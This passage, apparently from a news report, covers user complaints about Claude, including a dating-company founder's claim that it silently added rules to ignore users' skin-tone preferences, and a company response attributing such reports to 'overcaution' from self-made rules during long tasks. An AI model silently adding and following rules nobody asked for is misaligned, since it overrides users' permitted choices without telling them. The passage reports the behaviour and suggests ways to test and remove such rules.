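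Other complaints in November were unrelated to AI research. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, said Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task, and advised users to ask Claude to review and remove those rules. Because the rules are part of the context, an evaluator could run the same saved session with and without them to see whether they caused the problem.
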